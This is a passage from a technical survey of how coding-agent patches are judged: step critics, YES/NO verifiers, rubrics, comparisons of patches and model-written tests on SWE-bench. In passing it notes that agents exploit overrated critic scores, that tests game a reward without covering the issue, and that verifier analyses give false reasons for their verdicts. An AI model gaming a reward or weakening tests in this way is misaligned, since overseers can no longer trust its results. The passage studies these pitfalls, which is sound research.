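The YES/NO recipe gives each trajectory one label, however many steps it contains. Another approach is to train a model, often called a critic, to predict a value (how likely the attempt is to succeed from that point) after every action. A critic can score finished attempts and can also be used while the agent is still working.

*SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, an April 2025 post from the team behind the OpenHands scaffold, describes a critic built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and trained on attempts at SWE-Gym tasks. A small added output layer produces a number directly, so the critic doesn't need the words YES and NO.

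The training targets start from the end of the attempt. The last action gets a target of 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Each earlier action gets the target of the action after it, multiplied by a discount factor γ:

r_t = γ r_(t+1), with γ = 0.99

In a successful attempt of 50 actions, the last action has a target of 1, the 30th has 0.99^20 = 0.82, and the first has 0.99^49 = 0.61. In a failed attempt, every action has a target of 0. A sensible search at the start can therefore have a target of 0.61 in one attempt and 0 in another, depending on what the agent did later. The critic can learn something about that search only because it trains on many attempts and its prediction ends up near the average of their targets.

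The post calls this temporal-difference learning, but in that method the target for a step usually depends partly on the model's own prediction for the next step. The formula here only passes the final result backwards. If the system reads the score after the last action, the target at that point is the same 1 or 0 used to train a YES/NO verifier.

OpenHands then ran its agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to five times per task. The resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five. Some of that 5.8-point gain came from tests, because the system discarded patches that failed regression tests or tests written to reproduce the issue before submitting the remaining patch with the highest critic score. The team found its trained critic more effective than prompting an existing model to rank the attempts.

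The team later trained a critic to predict 24 features of an attempt, such as whether the agent misunderstood the request, along with its eventual outcome (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*). The features can be labelled from the trajectory alone, so they provide a training signal even for the many real coding sessions with no known outcome. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that only about 4% of session segments could be matched to data on whether the code survived in the project.

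On SWE-bench Verified tasks with both passing and failing attempts, this critic picked a passing patch from eight attempts 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random pick. Stopping at the first attempt that scored above a threshold gave a gain of 17.7 points over a random pick, with an average of 1.35 attempts. These percentages look high next to other results because the comparison leaves out every task that no attempt solved.

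### Using a critic to guide the agent

A critic that scores each step can help the agent choose its next action. Nebius' *Leveraging training and search for better software engineering agents* argues that such a critic is worth building because it can work alongside the best general models, whereas a specialised coding model soon falls behind them.

The same group developed the idea further in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the policy and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the critic. They trained the critic on 80,000 successful and failed trajectories.

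A chess program can try a move, explore what follows, and go back to try another, but a coding agent usually can't do this reliably. It works inside a container (an isolated copy of a computer system), and a saved container may not restore background programs or shared memory correctly. Replaying every command from the start is slow and can give different results.

Zainullina and colleagues therefore use one-step lookahead, which never requires returning to an earlier step. At each step, the policy proposes several actions, usually four. The critic scores them before any is run, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring one. Most of an agent's cost comes from processing its long history, so generating four short proposals instead of one adds little to the cost of running the policy, though running the critic costs extra.

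Their training targets are temporal-difference targets in the full sense. Each target mixes the critic's prediction for the next step with the target that comes back from the end of the attempt:

target_t = γ × [(1 − λ) × prediction_(t+1) + λ × target_(t+1)]

With λ = 1, only the final result counts, as in the OpenHands formula. With λ = 0, each target comes from the next prediction alone, except at the end. Suppose an agent makes a bad edit, later notices it by luck, and passes the tests. Ignoring the discount, λ = 1 gives the bad edit a target of 1. If the critic predicts only 0.3 for the following step and that step's own target is 1, λ = 0.7 gives the bad edit a target of 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.79, which partly reflects the critic's low prediction after the edit.

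The drawback is that the critic learns partly from its own errors. Zainullina and colleagues found that λ = 0.7 worked better for lookahead than either extreme, and that γ should be close to 1. Lower values of γ favour actions that seem to lead to a quick finish, and the agent then tends to skip steps such as reproducing the bug and running tests.

They ran most experiments on 50 tasks chosen at random from SWE-bench Verified, and compared lookahead with picking the best of several finished attempts.

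| Method | Qwen policy | GPT-4o policy |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| One attempt with lookahead | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Best of 5 attempts | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Best of 5 attempts with lookahead | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Best of 10 attempts | 37.6% | Not run |
| Best of 10 attempts with lookahead | 44.1% | Not run |

For the Qwen policy, one guided attempt did as well as the best of five unguided ones, and combining the two methods did better still. The GPT-4o results are also encouraging because the critic had never seen a GPT-4o trajectory in training. The baseline already includes some extra compute, since the system restarted an attempt up to ten times if it ended without the agent submitting a patch, for example because it ran out of context. This rule alone raised the Qwen policy from 16.2% to 22.8%.

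Fifty tasks is also a very small sample. The team repeated the Qwen runs to reduce random variation between them, but repetition doesn't help if the tasks happen to be unusually easy or hard. At a resolve rate of 40%, the choice of tasks alone gives a standard error of about 7 points. On all 500 tasks, the Qwen policy reached 40.8% with eight proposals per step and the best of 15 attempts. This figure is more reliable and still suggests a large improvement.

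On the same 50 tasks, lookahead did better with larger critics. Without the restart rule, it reached 26.8% with the 70-billion-parameter Llama critic and 21.0% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama. With Qwen critics of 72 and 7 billion parameters, it reached 22.8% and 20.2%. The large Qwen critic therefore beat the small Llama by less than one task. Size probably helps, but much of the apparent advantage comes from the largest Llama, the only model for which the team had tuned its training settings.

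*Thinking Longer, Not Larger* (2025) uses reward models and test runs only at key decision points, and reports 46% on SWE-bench Verified with a 32-billion-parameter model. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trains small critics to guide a coding agent during its run, and uses the same critic with six agents without retraining the agents.

Guidance also makes a critic's mistakes matter more. If the agent always takes the action with the highest score, it will tend to find actions that the critic overrates. Zainullina and colleagues saw signs of this, since failed attempts received higher average scores with lookahead than without it. Gains also levelled off at eight proposals per step. The researchers suggest retraining the critic repeatedly on the misleading trajectories that its guidance produces.

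## Training verifiers that inspect the repository or explain their verdict

A verifier that reads an attempt once and returns a score can't look up other code in the repository. Whether a patch works often depends on code outside the patch, such as the functions it calls and the functions that call it. If the trajectory includes neither that code nor a test run that uses it, the score is a guess.

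Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, give an example from Django, a Python web framework. In task 13670, Django formats two-digit years incorrectly for dates before the year 1000. One patch computes `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`. Python's built-in `format` would turn the year 476 into "0476", and the last two characters would be the correct "76". But this Django file defines its own `format` function, which expects a date instead of a number, so the patch crashes. The changed line doesn't show this, but a search of the file for `def format` does.

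Access to the repository helps only if the model knows what to look for. Ugare and Chandra asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether each of 200 patches, half of them correct, would get the same test results as the reference patch. It was right 86% of the time after a single reading of the issue and the two patches. When it could explore the repository and read the hidden tests without running them, it took about 20 steps and was right on two more patches, or 87% of the time.

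Accuracy reached 93% when the prompt also required the model to fill in a template by stating what each patch changes, tracing each test through the code, and giving evidence for every claim. This took about 38 steps. On 170 harder pairs of patches, the template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, but most of that gain came from pairs that behave the same. For pairs with different test results, accuracy rose only from 78.6% to 82.9%.

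Ugare and Chandra used general models without extra training. Several other projects train a model to collect evidence from the repository, to write an analysis before its verdict, or to write a checklist for judging patches.

### Gathering evidence before the verdict

The verifier in *Dockerless* needs no working environment for the repository. Its name refers to Docker, the container software that most projects use to run tests. The verifier works in three stages and uses the same Qwen model, with 9 billion parameters, for all of them.

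The model first reads the issue and the reference patch and writes two to four questions about where the fix belongs, what the code should do, which tests would show that it works, or what else might break. A separate copy of the model, called a sub-agent, then investigates each question with search commands such as `find` and `grep`. The sub-agents can read files but not change them, and they answer with file names and line numbers. Finally, the model reads the issue, the reference patch, the candidate patch and the answers, and outputs 1 if the candidate is correct or 0 if it is wrong. The score comes from the probabilities of those two outputs, as in a YES/NO verifier.

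In the published prompts, only the last stage receives the patch being judged, so one set of questions and answers could serve every attempt at a task. But the sub-agents don't know which functions the patch calls, so they can't use those calls to decide what to look up. In the Django example, they would report the local `format` function only if one of their questions happened to lead them to it.

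*Dockerless* created its training data by having a larger model, GLM-5, go through the same stages for patches with known test results. It kept only the runs whose verdict matched the tests, and dropped searches shorter than 4 turns or longer than 30. The smaller model then learned to reproduce the questions, searches and verdicts in the remaining runs, which covered 3,700 issues. Some of these runs may contain faulty reasoning, because there are only two possible verdicts and a teacher that misreads the code will often pick the right one by luck.

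The developers tested the verifier on 500 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and 276 attempts at tasks from Multi-SWE-bench Flash, which covers several programming languages. Half of the attempts in each group had passed. The table gives the AUC out of 100.

| Verifier | Type | SWE-bench Verified | Multi-SWE-bench Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dockerless | Trained | 81.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | General model | 75.9 | 59.5 |
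| GLM-5 | General model | 73.2 | 62.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | General model | 70.7 | 63.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General model | 69.4 | 58.5 |
| DeepSWE | Trained | 66.7 | 62.9 |
| R2E-Gym | Trained | 64.3 | 55.1 |
| SWE-Gym | Trained | 61.0 | 53.7 |
| OpenHands critic | Trained | 48.6 | 52.2 |

The four general models also received the reference patch, so the comparison with GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified is reasonably fair, and a 5.1-point lead is a strong result for such a small model. The 14.3-point lead over the DeepSWE verifier is harder to interpret. The older trained verifiers learned to judge attempts without a reference patch, and *Dockerless* includes no prompts to suggest that they received one in this test. If they didn't, much of the gap may come from having a correct answer to compare against.

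Exploring the repository seems to explain only a small part of the Dockerless verifier's performance. With no questions, the verifier still has an AUC of 78.3 on SWE-bench Verified. Four questions raise this to 81.0, but six give 79.6 and eight give 80.3. With 250 passing and 250 failing attempts, an AUC near 80 has a standard error of about 2 points, so the effect of the questions is uncertain. The model also learned to give verdicts with the answers provided, so one trained without them might do better than 78.3.

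The comparison also leaves out SWE-RM. In tests by Shum and colleagues, SWE-RM reached an AUC of 80.5 on one policy's attempts and 75.5 on another's without seeing a reference patch. Those attempts differ from the ones in this comparison, so the scores can't establish which verifier is better, but they suggest that the lead over the best earlier verifier may be much smaller than 14.3 points.

This verifier needs a reference patch, so it can't choose among attempts at an open issue, which doesn't have one yet. It can be used in training, where tasks taken from merged pull requests come with a reference patch. *Dockerless* uses its verifier to filter training data and to reward an agent.

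A correct patch can differ from the reference patch, so the similarity between them can be a misleading measure of correctness. In one task from the plotting library matplotlib, the issue concerned the colour of a text label. An agent fixed it with a short condition inside an existing line, whereas matplotlib's developers had restructured the code around a new variable. The agent's patch passed the tests, but its text similarity to the reference patch was only 0.468, and the DeepSWE verifier scored it 0.035. The Dockerless verifier scored it 0.996, with evidence from its sub-agents about how the code sets up both axes of a plot. This case was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often Dockerless gives a high score to a correct but unusual fix.

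### Writing an analysis before the answer

Hu and Chong trained their verifier, SWE-CRITIX, to read a trajectory, write an analysis of it and then answer YES or NO. The analysis might help a person check the verdict, whereas a score of 0.035 doesn't show what is supposedly wrong with a patch. Writing the analysis also lets the model work through the evidence before it answers.

Hu and Chong started from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that already wrote out its reasoning. For each issue with both a successful and a failed attempt, GPT-5.5 compared the two and explained why one worked and the other didn't. Each explanation summarises what the agent did, classifies its mistakes using a fixed list of types, and gives the causes of the success or failure. Comparing two attempts is easier than judging one alone, but the finished verifier is given only one, so they rewrote the explanations to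 suit single attempts. They then fine-tuned the Qwen model on 10,390 of the rewritten explanations.

They then used reinforcement learning on the other 91% of their training data, which has test results but no explanations. The model wrote eight analyses of each trajectory, and each analysis received a reward of +1 if its final answer agreed with the tests and −1 if it didn't.

Hu and Chong report that accuracy rose from 57% to 66% with fine-tuning and to 78% with reinforcement learning. However, about two thirds of the attempts in their test set are successes, so a program that always answers YES would also be right 66% of the time. The next table makes this comparison for each source of tasks, using their published counts.

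| Source of test tasks | Always YES | Original model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 67.8% | 59.8% | 51.8% | 62.4% |
| SWE-rebench | 65.5% | 56.2% | 71.4% | 78.4% |
| SWE-smith | 66.1% | 56.0% | 66.1% | 81.5% |
| All | 66.2% | 56.6% | 65.6% | 78.1% |

The original model's readable answers were almost all YES (37,091, against 68 NO), and its accuracy fell below 66% because many of its responses contained no readable answer. The fine-tuned model only matches the accuracy of always answering YES, but it learned to distinguish successes from failures to some extent. It recognises 67% of the successes and 62% of the failures, whereas always answering YES would recognise all of the successes and none of the failures.

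Reinforcement learning raised the share of successful attempts that the model recognises to 85%, but the share of failed attempts only to 64%, so the final model still approves more than a third of the failures. On R2E-Gym tasks it recognises 52% of the failures, hardly better than random guessing, and its overall accuracy is lower than it would be if it always answered YES.

Hu and Chong suggest that the verifier does worse on R2E-Gym because less of the training data came from it. The labels may also contribute, since R2E-Gym's tests can require behaviour that the issue never mentions, and a verifier could not reliably predict those failures from the trajectory.

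It's also unclear whether the written analysis improves the verdict. The most informative comparison would be with an ordinary YES/NO verifier trained on the same data, but Hu and Chong didn't train one. Their method also takes a lot of compute. Fine-tuning took 15 hours on 128 of Huawei's AI chips, and reinforcement learning took another 533 hours on 128 chips of a newer type. Training SWE-RM took only about 20 hours on four servers for a similar number of trajectories.

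A bare YES or NO also leaves many attempts tied when the verifier is used for selection. The probability of YES at the end of the analysis could break ties, but the analysis has usually reached an answer by then, so the probabilities may all be close to 0 or 1. Hu and Chong leave for future work both the accuracy of the analyses and uses such as rewarding an agent.

They class SWE-CRITIX as a verifier of the whole process because it reads everything the agent did. They class SWE-Review as a trained verifier that also writes text but judges only the outcome of an attempt, such as the submitted patch.

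### Comparing patches in writing

A verifier can also get some of the missing context from other attempts at the same task. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces R4P, a 32-billion-parameter verifier that reads an issue and four patches together, writes a comparison, and then lists the patches it classifies as correct. It needs no repository, trajectory or reference patch. If one patch changes a function and another changes its caller, each gives the model some information about the code around the other.

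To build training data, Xu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce six patches for each SWE-Gym task, ran the tests, and formed 7,599 groups of four patches. The reward in reinforcement learning was the share of the model's four verdicts that were right. When they trained a model to judge one patch at a time, progress was unstable, and the best result barely beat ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute this to lucky guesses, which are much more common with one verdict than with four.

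On 1,340 patches, half of them correct, the untrained model was right 55.9% of the time when it judged patches one at a time and 61.9% when it judged them in groups of four. Training raised the accuracy in groups to 72.2%. GPT-5 reached 76.2% with no special training. The verifier was most accurate, at about 90%, when the four patches were either very similar or very different. Its verdict on a patch can therefore depend on which other patches are in the group.

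Xu and colleagues also publish one of R4P's analyses in full, which shows that readers can infer little about the reasoning behind a verdict from the fact that it is correct. The task involves Django's middleware, components that process each web request. Django prepares an object called a handler for each component. If a component then disabled itself, the prepared handler stayed in place and interfered with the next component. Two of the patches fix this by storing the prepared handler separately until it is clear that the component will run. The other two create the component before preparing the handler, which doesn't work.

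The verifier approved both correct patches and one of the two wrong ones. It rejected the other wrong patch, although the two make the same mistake. Its analysis gave a false reason for this correct rejection, that the patch creates the component after preparing the handler, when the code actually creates it before. In training, this analysis would have earned a reward of 0.75 because three of the four verdicts were correct.

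A reader who trusts such an analysis could be worse off than one who has only a score, because the detail makes the verdict look better supported than it is. Rewarding correct verdicts does not directly prevent this. An explanation is more useful if someone can check its parts separately.

### Writing a checklist from the repository

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, split the judgement of a patch into many smaller ones. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 first explores the repository for up to 30 turns and writes a checklist, or rubric, for the issue. GPT-5 then marks each patch against every item, using only the issue, the rubric and the patch, without running any code.

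The items fall into four groups: the files and functions the patch should change, the requirements stated in the issue, shortcuts and side effects such as weakening a test, and how the program should behave when it runs. Each item has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (essential). The score is the total weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight of all items. Rubrics written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 average more than 20 items, so patches tie less often than they do when scored with a handful of tests.

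To test selection, Raghavendra and colleagues had two policies attempt each SWE-bench Verified task 16 times. They compared rubrics with four other ways of choosing a patch, none of which used the trajectory.

| Method | Best@16, Qwen3-32B | Best@16, Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Patch most similar to the other attempts | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 49.0% |
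| Similarity to a patch by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5 scoring each patch directly | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubrics | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Rubrics gave the best results for both policies and achieved more than half of the possible gain over a random choice. They beat GPT-5's direct scores by 3.5 points for one policy and 4.0 for the other, or about 18 and 20 tasks. The comparison doesn't include a verifier that reads trajectories, because Raghavendra and colleagues didn't want the agent's own comments to sway the choice.

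In a test of how much exploring the repository helps, Claude wrote rubrics from the issue alone. This lowered the resolve rate for Qwen3-32B by 4.0 points, to slightly below the rate with GPT-5's direct scores. For Qwen3-Coder it lowered the rate by only 1.4 points, so most of the benefit there came from having a checklist at all.

Exploring the repository makes the rubric items more specific. For one issue about how a parser handles comparisons, the rubric written without exploration vaguely requires changes to the relevant code paths, while the one written with it requires a method called `visit_Compare` in a particular class. The second requirement is much easier to check, but a correct patch that solves the problem elsewhere would lose points, just as it would under an overly strict test.

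The developers' own fixes pass all the hidden tests, yet they average only 0.82 on Claude Sonnet 4.5's rubrics. They often lose points on items about which files and functions to change. Passing patches also lose some points for real problems that the tests miss, so a low score doesn't always mean the rubric is wrong.

Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, tried to make rubrics less tied to one solution. They tell the rubric writer that any correct implementation must be able to satisfy every item, and they hide the weights from the judge. They set the approximate number of items, N, from the number of lines changed in the reference patch, L:

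N = min(60, round(8 + L/12))

A 40-line fix gets about 11 items and a 120-line fix about 18. The rubric writer learns nothing else about the reference patch.

Gerek and colleagues scored 7,291 patches from 15 coding systems on SWE-bench Verified. They computed the AUC separately for each of the 400 tasks that had both passing and failing patches, and the average was 0.826. Recognising easy issues can't raise this figure because each comparison stays within one task. But passing patches that resemble the reference patch still score higher than other passing patches, so the new instructions didn't fully solve the problem.

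The judge also misses some defects that would stop the code from running. In the Django example, it sees the faulty call but can't open the file, which defines its own `format` function. The rubric writer could see that file but would have to anticipate that a patch might call this function by mistake.

### Training a model to write the checklist

The quality of the rubrics depends heavily on the model that writes them. When GPT-5 judged Qwen3-Coder's attempts, Raghavendra and colleagues got a resolve rate of about 54% with rubrics by the strongest commercial models and about 43% with rubrics by Qwen3-32B. Some of that gap is unrelated to judging code, because Qwen3-32B produced a usable rubric file for only 74.6% of the tasks. Without one, every attempt scores 0, so the choice is no better than random.

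They then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 2,000 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploring repositories and writing rubrics. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on 4,696 labelled examples as a YES/NO verifier that reads the issue and the patch. The trained rubric writer led to clearly better patch selection than the YES/NO verifier or the untrained rubric writers. It also made fewer formatting errors, and its rubrics were much more similar to Claude's.

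Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that writing rubrics is a better training objective than answering YES or NO. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the trained rubric writer had GPT-5 as its grader throughout their experiments, while the model answering YES or NO was a 32-billion-parameter model working alone. When GPT-5 scored the patches directly, without a rubric, its results were only about 4 points worse than with Claude's rubrics. Separating the effect of the training objective from that of the grader would require having Qwen3-32B grade the patches with the rubrics as well.

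This kind of training also uses different labels from the others. The rubric writer learns to imitate Claude without seeing which patches passed, so it inherits Claude's errors, but errors in the hidden tests don't enter its training data directly. Test results can still influence rubrics. Gerek and colleagues, for example, used them to choose the wording of their instructions.

Trained rubric writers may also produce items that are easier to grade consistently. When GPT-5 marked the same items five times, its marks varied for 2% of the items written by Claude and 9% of those written by the untrained Qwen3-32B. Raghavendra and colleagues checked only 100 items from each model, but the difference fits their view that clear, self-contained items are less open to interpretation. By comparison, a stronger judge made little difference to the resolve rate, which was 52.6% with GPT-5-mini and 55.0%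 with GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, each with a margin of about 2.2 points.

### Inputs and cost per judgement

All of the methods receive the issue and the patch or trajectory being judged. They differ most in what other information about the task they require.

| Method | Other inputs | Result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dockerless | Reference patch, repository | Score | About 180 seconds per attempt |
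| SWE-CRITIX | None | Analysis and YES or NO | Not reported |
| R4P | Three other patches | Comparison and list of correct patches | Under 1 second per patch |
| Rubrics (Raghavendra and colleagues) | Repository | Mark for each item and score | $0.245 per task, $0.003 per patch |
| Rubrics (Gerek and colleagues) | Repository, length of reference patch | Mark for each item and score | $0.25 per task, $0.005 per patch |
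| Template (Ugare and Chandra) | Reference patch, hidden tests, repository | Written trace and verdict | About 38 steps per patch |

All of these methods except Dockerless and the template can be used on an open issue, although the version by Gerek and colleagues would need a different rule for rubric length. SWE-CRITIX needs no access to the repository, but its training and test trajectories were at most 64,000 tokens long and all came from one policy in one scaffold. R4P and the rubrics judge patches without the trajectory, so they are easier to use with a new agent.

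Exploring the repository once per task is much cheaper than exploring it once per patch. Raghavendra and colleagues spent an average of $0.29 to write a rubric and grade 16 attempts, or less than $0.02 per attempt. Writing and running tests cost $0.52, and writing a patch for comparison cost $0.74. Most of the saving disappears when there is only one attempt to judge, because the rubric alone costs about $0.25.

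The 180 seconds for *Dockerless* comes from its use in reinforcement learning, where the verifier judges each patch twice and averages the scores. An average attempt by the agent took 2,308 seconds, so the verifier accounted for about 7% of the total time. Xu and colleagues report an average of 50 seconds to run a task's tests on the reference patch, so avoiding tests doesn't necessarily save time. The larger saving is not having to build an environment in which the tests can run.

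Compute matters more for a verifier that judges individual steps, since one attempt can contain a hundred of them. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a way to use the verifier on only some steps. A model first assesses how uncertain the agent seems, how important the step is and how much harm a mistake could do. If any of these is high, the system samples several possible actions and the verifier chooses one. Otherwise the agent continues without the verifier.

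## Training models to write tests that judge patches

A verifier that uses rubrics or written analyses predicts what a program will do without running it. Running a test shows what the program does for at least one input. In the Django task with the two-digit years, a test that formats a date from the year 476 would crash on the faulty patch, exposing the error even if nobody noticed that the file defines its own `format` function.

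Writing the test is the hard part because it has to fail on the original code and on wrong fixes but pass on any correct one, and the model has only the issue and the original code to work from.

### R2E-Gym's testing agent

Jain and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write tests for judging patches. This testing agent has the same tools as their coding agent. It reads the project's existing tests, writes ten of its own, then runs them and uses the output to correct them. Each test prints "Issue resolved", "Issue reproduced" or, if something unexpected happens, "Other issues".

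One published test script covers a SymPy issue about parsing comparisons. When a user asks SymPy to parse `1 < 2` without evaluating it, SymPy should return the comparison itself, not the value "true". The first test parses this text and checks that the result prints as an unevaluated comparison. Other tests repeat the check with "greater than" and with chains such as `1 < x < 2`.

The model was trained on 2,203 records of Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing tests. Jain and colleagues filtered these records only lightly, keeping both good and bad examples. The model learned to write tests the way Claude does, but its training didn't reward it for writing tests that distinguish correct patches from wrong ones.

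As a formula, the score of patch k among K patches for the same issue is

s_k = number of generated tests that patch k passes, if RS_k = max(RS_1, ..., RS_K)

s_k = 0, otherwise

Here RS_k is the patch's score on the regression tests. The filter is relative, so if every patch breaks some tests, it keeps those that break the fewest. It can eliminate a correct patch when the issue asks to change behaviour that an old test still checks.

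Using this score to choose among 26 attempts per task raised the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 34.4% to 43.7%. The execution-free verifier reached a similar 42.8%, while perfect selection would reach 64.4%.

### How generated tests go wrong

A generated test may not reproduce the bug, in which case it passes on the original code and can't show whether a patch fixes the issue. It may also reject the correct fix, usually because the test has a bug or raises an exception. Jain and colleagues found that a large share of generated tests had one of these two faults. In a script they published for a Django issue, most of the tests stop with errors unrelated to the patch.

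A test without either fault can still be too weak to distinguish correct patches from wrong ones, because both pass it. The most harmful tests are toxic tests, which pass a wrong patch and fail a correct one.

Jain and colleagues measured the last two problems by comparing the best result of any correct patch on a test with the best result of any wrong patch. A test is distinguishing if the two results differ, and toxic if a wrong patch passes and no correct patch does. For most tasks, fewer than 20% of the tests were distinguishing. Toxic tests were rare overall, but they made up as much as 10% of the tests on a small set of tasks.

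The 20% figure includes toxic tests, so helpful distinguishing tests make up a smaller share. But a test can be useful without counting as distinguishing. If it accepts the correct patch and rejects nine out of ten wrong ones, it doesn't count, because the tenth wrong patch passes, even though it removes most of the bad candidates.

Suppose there are three patches for the `kernS` issue, in which the function crashes on `(2*x)/(x-1)`. Patch A is correct. Patch B catches the crash and returns the user's text unchanged, and patch C leaves the crash in place. All three pass the regression tests. The testing agent writes four tests:

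- Test 1 calls the function on `x + 1`, which never crashed.
- Test 2 calls it on `(2*x)/(x-1)` and checks only that it doesn't crash.
- Test 3 imports the function from the wrong file, so it always fails.
- Test 4 checks that the result prints as `(2*x)/(x-1)`. SymPy prints the correct expression as `2*x/(x - 1)`, so the correct patch fails.

| Patch | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Score after three tests | Test 4 | Final score |
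|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | Pass | Pass | Fail | 2 | Fail | 2 |
| B (wrong) | Pass | Pass | Fail | 2 | Pass | 3 |
| C (wrong) | Pass | Fail | Fail | 1 | Fail | 1 |

After three tests, A and B tie, and the system has to guess or use other information, such as a learned score. Test 4, which is toxic, breaks the tie in favor of B, the wrong patch, so the system submits it. Test 4 is also the only one of the four that counts as distinguishing, since B passes Test 2 as well.

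More tests would help if their errors were independent, because one toxic test would then matter less among many good ones. But several tests written by the same model may contain the same mistake about how SymPy prints expressions.

### Tests from a prompted model

Researchers used generated tests to choose patches before they trained models to write such tests. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write 40 tests for each issue from the issue text and an example of the format. They ran each test on the original code and dropped those that didn't print "Issue reproduced". Of the rest, they kept the one that appeared most often, ignoring differences in comments, spacing and names.

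The system then keeps the patches that break the fewest regression tests, after GPT-4o has removed old tests that a correct fix might break. From these, it keeps the patches that pass the generated test and submits the most common one. If no patch passes the generated test, the system ignores it.

This produced a test that reproduced the issue for 213 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. Only 94 of those tests passed on the reference patch, which is the developers' own fix. Xia and colleagues attribute some of the failures to issues that don't give enough information to write a complete test.

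Even so, the tests improved selection. Choosing the most common patch resolved 77 tasks, adding regression tests raised this to 81, and adding the generated test raised it to 96. Picking a correct patch whenever one was available would have resolved 126. These unreliable tests probably helped because a test that rejects every patch is ignored, so a bad test does harm only if it accepts a wrong patch and rejects the correct ones.

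*DPIAgent* (2026), a more recent prompted system, rewrites the issue in five styles and writes one test for each version, including the original. A coding agent also writes three trial patches, and the system prefers the test that changes from fail to pass on the most patches. This removes tests that no patch can pass, but it may also favour weak tests, since a test that checks very little will accept more patches, including wrong ones.

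It's hard to tell from R2E-Gym how much training a model to write tests improves on prompting one. When Jain and colleagues combined tests with a learned score, their trained agent's tests gave a resolve rate of 51.0%, against 48.8% with tests from Agentless, a difference of 11 tasks. Their agent also explores the repository and runs its tests before submitting them, which Agentless doesn't do when it writes a test, so some of the gain may come from that rather than from training.

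### Rewarding a test for failing, then passing

The simplest way to train a model to write tests is to have it imitate good examples. In *SWE-Tester*, Soni, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models on 41,000 examples from 2,600 repositories. This raised the models' success rate by up to 10 percentage points on SWT-Bench Verified, a benchmark for tests that reproduce issues.

In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter model to write both patches and tests. During reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward of 1 for a test that failed on the original code and passed after the reference patch was applied, and 0 otherwise.

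At selection time, the model writes 40 patches and 40 sets of changes to the project's test files. The system discards any set that doesn't produce a failure on the original code, then gives each patch the score

S = (failing tests that now pass / all failing tests) + (passing tests that still pass / all passing tests)

The counts cover all the remaining sets. If a patch fixes 30 of 50 failing tests and preserves 980 of 1,000 passing tests, it scores 0.60 + 0.98 = 1.58. Breaking one previously passing test lowers this score by only 0.001, whereas under R2E-Gym's formula the patch would score zero if any rival patch broke none.

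The resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 48.0% with one patch and one test to 60.4% with 40 of each. Because both numbers increased together, the gain doesn't show how much the tests contributed. Three patches and three tests did better than a majority vote among 40 patches, which is more useful evidence of the tests' value. Selection still did worse than it would have with the hidden tests, and Yang and colleagues see room to improve the test writer. They also noticed that some tests earned the reward during training without properly covering the issue.

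The reward allows this because it doesn't involve any wrong patches. Test 2 in the `kernS` example fails on the original code and passes on the correct fix, so it would receive the full reward, but patch B also passes it. Weak tests like this let many wrong patches through. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), 50 of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed generated tests (22%) failed the withheld tests, as did 58 of the 176 GPT-4o patches (33%).

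*OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, therefore uses a stricter standard. It counts generated tests as successful only if they pass on the reference patch and fail on every patch in a set known to be wrong.

### ExecCritic: rewarding tests that separate patches

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar standard into training. It uses one agent to write tests and another to repair the code, both starting from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The test agent has no access to the repair agent's patch.

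Separate agents write the patch and the test because an agent that misreads an issue can make the same mistake in both. If a bug occurs only with an empty list and the agent overlooks that case, it may leave the bug in place, test only non-empty lists, and conclude that the patch works. Separate agents can still share a misunderstanding, especially if they start from the same model, but the patch no longer directly influences the test.

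The test agent submits a test, the command that runs it, and a description of the behaviour it checks. The system runs the test on the original code, where it must fail without a technical error. Otherwise, the agent can try again, up to five submissions in all.

The agent first learns to imitate 5,000 test-writing trajectories from a DeepSeek model. It then trains for 200 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each attempt's reward with those of other attempts at the same task. The agent makes eight attempts per issue, and the system runs each submitted test on the original code, the reference patch, and up to eight other patches whose hidden-test results are known.

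The system uses the other patches to compute balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct patches that pass the generated test and the share of wrong patches that fail it. The reward is then as follows.

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid submission | −0.2 |
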